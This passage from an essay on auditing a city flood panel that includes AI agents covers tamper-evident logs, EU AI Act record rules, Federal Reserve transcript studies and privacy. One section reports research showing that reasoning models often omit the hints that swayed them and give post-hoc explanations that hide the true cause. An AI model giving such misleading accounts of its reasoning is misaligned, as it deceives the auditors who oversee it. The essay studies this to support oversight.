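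Sometimes a panel must delete an entry, for instance if a resident posts someone's medical details by mistake. The log can allow for this by linking only the hashes of messages and storing the texts separately. The city could then delete a text, leave the chain intact, and note who removed the text, when and why. For short messages, the software should add random characters before hashing and delete them along with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a deleted "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and comparing the results with the stored hash. The city should require the auditor's consent for deletions, so that no panel member can remove evidence alone.

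### When an AI system's stated reasons mislead

An intact log can preserve a misleading explanation, although DoltHub also claims that an agent's logic has "nowhere" to hide when the record contains every step. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if the prompt affects the answer through that reasoning. If something in the prompt changes the answer by another route, the reasoning may look plausible without showing why the system answered as it did.

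In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Young added hints to the questions, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The exact figures are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

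Some models write out their thinking before they give a final answer, and the city should store this text too where the supplier makes it available. In a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A record of only what agents posted to the group would lose many of these signs.

Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards may reveal even less. When Hu and Qu's models gave up a correct answer after reading repeated lines attributed to no speaker, the researchers asked them to justify the new one. Of the explanations, 95% gave reasons about the question's subject matter, and only 1.4% mentioned that the model had reconsidered. The flood panel's agents might likewise cite maintenance costs to explain why they turned against the pumps, without mentioning the hidden text in the builder's brochure.

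The auditor could apply the removal test described earlier to the brochure by rerunning the agents from their stored inputs, without the hidden text, to see whether they still turn against the pumps. The auditor should do this soon after the vote, because the model's supplier may withdraw the version the agents used.

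## Disclosure rules and how being recorded changes a discussion

An auditor can rerun the flood panel's agents only if someone has kept their inputs and must hand them over. The law requires some records of AI systems and opens some officials' chatbot conversations to the public, but neither kind of record has to contain the group's arguments. Wider access also has a drawback, because people may speak differently when they expect others to read what they say. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where publishing transcripts seems to have made some members prepare better and disagree less.

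### Logs and public records

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

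These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Agents that help to write a flood plan may not count as high-risk. If they did, six months would be short, because the city might not have started building the wall by then. But the Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so the city could argue for a longer one.

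The contents of the log are a bigger limitation. Article 12 is meant to let people trace how a system functioned. A log could probably do that by showing when the drafting agent ran and which files it opened, without recording the care-home owner's objection or any reply to it.

Public-records laws can cover the text of officials' conversations with AI. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain conversations that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had with ChatGPT. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Reporters in Washington State used public-records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

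A chat log contains an official's questions and the chatbot's answers, but not what the official did with them. Helming and Marsh propose a short record that would show this. In their worked example, an official lists the people affected by a traffic policy and their interests before opening the chatbot, and sends the list to a manager. The manager can see what changed afterwards and ask whether the changes came from the official or the chatbot. If the file doesn't show which prompts the official used, what they checked and what they changed, the manager should return the draft. The guidelines are voluntary, so an outside auditor couldn't insist on them.

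### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one time.

Staff began taping the meetings in the 1970s to help them write minutes. They later recorded over the tapes, which members believed had been erased, but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The committee soon agreed to release its old transcripts once they were five years old, and members assumed that future ones would be released too.

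Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they expected others to read it. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) studied the four years on either side of the change. They looked separately at the discussion of the economic outlook, for which members prepare, and the discussion of interest rates, in which members react to the chairman's proposal.

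After the change, members spoke 29.9% more words in the interest-rate discussion but made 15.7% fewer separate statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions. They also mentioned 44.6% more numbers, and the meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches.

Publication may not explain all of this. The economy and the way economists talked about interest rates were changing. The Federal Reserve also began to edit transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interjections.

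### Comparing newcomers with veterans

To separate the effect of publication from these other changes, Hansen and colleagues compared members by experience. Newcomers have more to gain from looking competent, because outsiders know less about them. If publication changes behaviour through people's concern for their careers, it should change newcomers most. The comparison uses this equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *ηE*ᵢₜ + *φT*ₜ*E*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

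Here *y*ᵢₜ measures how member *i* spoke at meeting *t*, such as the number of questions. *α*ᵢ captures the member's usual style, *δ*ₜ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, and *E*ᵢₜ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve. *T*ₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The important number is *φ*, which measures how much the effect of each year of experience changed after 1993.

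The value of *φ* for numbers mentioned in the outlook discussion was −0.21, so a newcomer's use of numbers rose by 4.2 per meeting (20 × 0.21) relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The table gives the main results, with the third column calculated from the published values of *φ*.

| Discussion | Measure | Newcomer's change relative to a colleague with 20 more years | Published percentage |
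|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | Numbers mentioned | +4.2 | +48.1% |
| Outlook | Share of speech about data | +0.8 percentage points | +24.3% |
| Interest rates | Numbers mentioned | +1.6 | +77.8% |
| Interest rates | Separate statements | −1.6 | −33.7% |
| Interest rates | Questions | −0.5 | −52.1% |
| Interest rates | Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | +3 percentage points | +3.5% |

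The percentages are less reliable than the third column because they don't all use the same baseline. The 77.8% implies that members had mentioned about 2.1 numbers each in the interest-rate discussion, but the average increase of 44.6% implies about 4.2. With the higher baseline, 77.8% would be about 39%.

Hansen and colleagues interpret the extra numbers and data as discipline, meaning that newcomers gathered more information before the meeting. The range of topics newcomers covered in the outlook discussion also widened relative to veterans, which fits this explanation.

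A placebo test weakens the evidence on numbers. The researchers repeated the analysis on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the outlook discussion again rose relative to veterans', by 47.5%, almost the same as after the real change. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero, and the researchers attribute it to chance. The share of speech about data is better evidence, because it moved in the opposite direction in the placebo test.

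The interest-rate discussion showed signs that members were conforming to the group. Newcomers spoke less often than veterans, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics. But agreement with Greenspan, the most direct measure of conformity, rose by only three percentage points when software estimated it from the topics each member discussed. The increase was not statistically significant when the software sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40, or when the researchers used disagreements that a person had identified by reading.

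### Weighing discipline against conformity

If newcomers had more to contribute but were less willing to say it, the overall effect could go either way. Hansen and colleagues therefore measured influence, using an idea similar to the one behind Google's original ranking of web pages. A member's influence *w*ᵢ is

*w*ᵢ = Σ *s*ᵢⱼ × *w*ⱼ, added up over all members *j*

where *s*ᵢⱼ measures how closely the topics *j* discussed later resemble the ones *i* had raised earlier. A member scores highly if influential colleagues take up the same topics.

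After 1993, newcomers' influence within a meeting rose by 1.8% to 6.7% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

The influence score can't fully settle the question, because conformity might raise it too. A newcomer who sticks to the committee's favourite topics will resemble whatever colleagues discuss next, even without influencing them. This is a particular problem for the score for influence from one meeting to the next. The researchers calculated it from the interest-rate discussions, where newcomers had started to sound more like the group. The score for influence within a meeting has less of this problem, because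 it starts from the outlook discussion, where newcomers had become more distinctive.

### Disagreement in speech and in votes

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. In their 2004 working paper, they found that it did, both on current interest rates and on the committee's stated leaning about future ones. They compared the whole committee before and after 1993, so other changes during those years could have contributed.

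The data behind this work also shows why an overseer would want transcripts. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, recorded whether each member accepted or disputed Greenspan's interest-rate proposal between 1989 and 1997. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3% of the time. The transcripts contain about 178 spoken disagreements over rates, and there were about 55 dissenting votes. Meade suggests that members may have kept small disagreements out of their votes to protect the institution or support the chairman.

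These are corrected figures. Meade first published rates of 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, which greatly overstated how much disagreement the votes had hidden. Two other economists, Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni, alerted her to an error. Her broad conclusions held after the correction.

Official dissents show a much larger change after 1993, but only among governors. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) reports totals for 1957–2013 and 1994–2013, and the table's figures for 1957–1993 are calculated from these.

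| Members | Dissents, 1957–1993 | Dissents, 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 204 (5.5 a year) | 4 (0.2 a year) |
| Regional presidents | 169 (4.6 a year) | 72 (3.6 a year) |

Calomiris and Mamaysky argue that governors now negotiate their disagreements before the meeting. The governors work in the same buildings, and Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain his views. If the main argument takes place in those visits, it won't be in the transcript.

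But the transcripts may not be why governors dissented less. The committee had published votes by name long before 1993, so their dissents were already public. The earlier average also includes an unusual period. *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) found that dissents rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both high. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's public unity to the power of its chair. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) forecasts a lasting rise in dissent, depending partly on who leads the Federal Reserve. If dissent rises while the committee still publishes its transcripts, publication will look like a weaker explanation for the earlier decline.

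### Different questions about the same meetings

Most of these findings can be true together. For example, a member can arrive better prepared, ask fewer questions and vote with the chairman. Counts of words that signal reasoned argument showed no separate effect of publication, which is also consistent with less disagreement, because people can give reasons for a view they all share.

Changes in wording are harder to interpret. In *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg report that after the reform, the language of the meetings became more like that of the committee's public summaries, and members used the word "think" much less. They attribute this to a change in the meetings themselves rather than in the transcription. But the light editing that Hansen and colleagues mention could also have removed a few phrases such as "I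 think".

Researchers disagree about who changed most. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out, and suggest that regional presidents worry more about their careers. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president. In their data on 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008, governors' disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points after 1993, from 29%, while presidents' disagreement fell by only two to four points.

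Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans over eight years under one chairman, while Iaryczower and colleagues compared governors with presidents over almost four decades. Iaryczower and colleagues also doubt that preparation matters much, since every member has capable staff to gather data.

They nevertheless conclude that publication helped. In their model, each member leans towards higher or lower rates and receives an imperfect signal of which the economy needs. Publication encourages members to hide their leanings to look competent and unbiased. They estimate that this improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, with a gain overall. On this account, some of the lost disagreement was bias, and the committee was better off without it. The conclusion depends on the model, because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was correct.

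Publication also made the regional presidents more responsive to conditions in their own regions. They argued for lower interest rates when unemployment in their region rose above the national rate, a link that was clear only after 1993. Residents on the flood panel might similarly defend their own streets more firmly if their neighbours could read the record, which might bring out useful local knowledge or make compromise harder.

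For an overseer, even a small effect on the discussion could outweigh the effect of checking it. Suppose that a city's decisions would contain 100 flaws with a private record. At the first section's invented starting figures, the overseer corrects 7.2 of them and 92.8 remain. Now suppose that publication doubles the chance that someone opens the record to 40%, but members voice fewer doubts, so that only 60% of flaws leave a mark:

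0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.096

The share of flaws corrected rises to 9.6%. If better preparation also reduces the original flaws to 90, about 81 remain after correction. If less disagreement instead increases them to 110, about 99 remain, more than with the private record. A city that counted only the flaws its auditors caught would miss this difference.

### When having to justify a decision helps

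Laboratory experiments give some idea of which outcome to expect. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed studies of accountability, in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone else. Accountability made people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned of it before forming an opinion. It also helped if they didn't know the audience's views and saw the audience as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons.

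When people knew what the audience thought, they tended to move towards that view. They tended to defend their own position if they had already committed to it before learning that they would have to explain themselves. Careful thought didn't always help, because people who expected to justify a judgement sometimes gave more weight to irrelevant information.

People who expected an audience to examine how they had reached a decision generally judged better than people who expected it to examine only the result. The flood panel's auditor could therefore announce at the start that the auditor will check which surveys the panel consulted and how it answered objections. If the panel knew that the auditor wanted the wall finished by spring, it would be more likely to fill the record with arguments for the wall.

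This research may help explain why the Federal Reserve's newcomers behaved differently in the two discussions. Greenspan said little while members described the economy, and newcomers became more distinctive. He opened the interest rate discussion with his own proposal, and newcomers moved closer to the group. Nobody randomly assigned when he spoke, so this explanation remains a guess. The flood panel could still easily ask its chair to speak last.

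### Delay, hidden names and restricted access

A city can also limit who reads the record and when. Delaying publication doesn't remove its effect on the discussion, judging by the Federal Reserve, whose members seem to have changed their behaviour even though the public wouldn't read the record for five years. An auditor who has to approve the flood plan before the city spends any money can't wait, so the city would have to give the auditor access immediately and delay access only for the public.

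Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues support this division because prepared statements should benefit from the discipline of being published, while free debate is more at risk from conformity.

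Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, wrote a 2014 review of the Bank of England's disclosure rules. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade expects him to seek more open debate at the Fed's meetings.

The Bank's division would suit an economist who wants to know why each member voted as they did. It would suit the flood auditor badly if the city used it to decide what to keep as well as what to publish, because the care-home owner raised her objection in an ordinary discussion and a supporter of the wall would have no reason to mention it in a prepared statement. The city could instead keep records of both the discussion and the statements, show both to the auditor and publish only the statements.

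Hiding names would protect people less in a small group than in a large one. A reader who saw "Participant 4" describe water coming up through the drains of a care home would know who was speaking. Anonymity might also lead members to prepare less carefully, because they gain little from preparing well if nobody can tell who did. If the city replaces names with fixed labels and gives the auditor the key, the auditor can still follow how each person's position changed.

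If only auditors could read the records, members might prepare for the auditors' questions without worrying about how a sentence would look in a newspaper. The Federal Reserve studies didn't test this arrangement, and the laboratory experiments suggest it would work only if members didn't know which conclusion the auditor preferred.

### Privacy

The city's restrictions on access may not be enough if a public-records law covers the flood panel. A resident or journalist could then request the record of the whole discussion, whatever the city had promised the panel's members. Before the first meeting, the city should find out which parts it could lawfully withhold and tell the panel. If it promised confidentiality and later had to release the record, it would expose members who had spoken candidly because of that promise.

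A full record also contains information about people who never agreed to take part. The care-home owner might describe a resident's illness to explain why an evacuation would be dangerous. The auditor needs to know that some residents can't leave quickly, but not who they are. Someone could replace the name and diagnosis with "a resident who can't be moved without an ambulance" in the public version and give the auditor the original only if the claim is disputed.

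Keeping records longer helps later inquiries but leaves more time for leaks and misuse. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months unless other laws, particularly those on personal data, require otherwise, so a city can't treat it as permission to keep everything. The city could keep the arguments and evidence for the life of the wall and delete private details once the auditor has finished with them.

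### Meetings recorded by AI

None of the Federal Reserve studies covers a meeting in which an AI system takes the notes, and there is little direct evidence on how people speak in front of one. An AI note-taker could change what people say more than the old tapes did. Greenspan's colleagues expected people to read long transcripts years later, but an AI system can search a discussion the same day for everything one person said.

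Calomiris and Mamaysky welcome this kind of scrutiny, arguing that if software can detect inconsistency and evasion in central bankers' words, officials will find it easier to adopt and defend a clear strategy. But the earlier move towards prepared remarks suggests that people might learn to write for the software. If the members of a flood panel had their own AI tools polish every message, the record might be consistent but contain very few doubts.

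The panel's three AI agents have no careers to protect, so the theory behind these studies doesn't apply to them in the same way. A city could test them directly by running the same discussion several times, telling the agents in half of the runs that an auditor will read everything, and counting the objections they raise. To test the effect on the five residents, it could name each speaker in the notes of some panels but not others, then ask each resident privately whether they had kept a concern to themselves.
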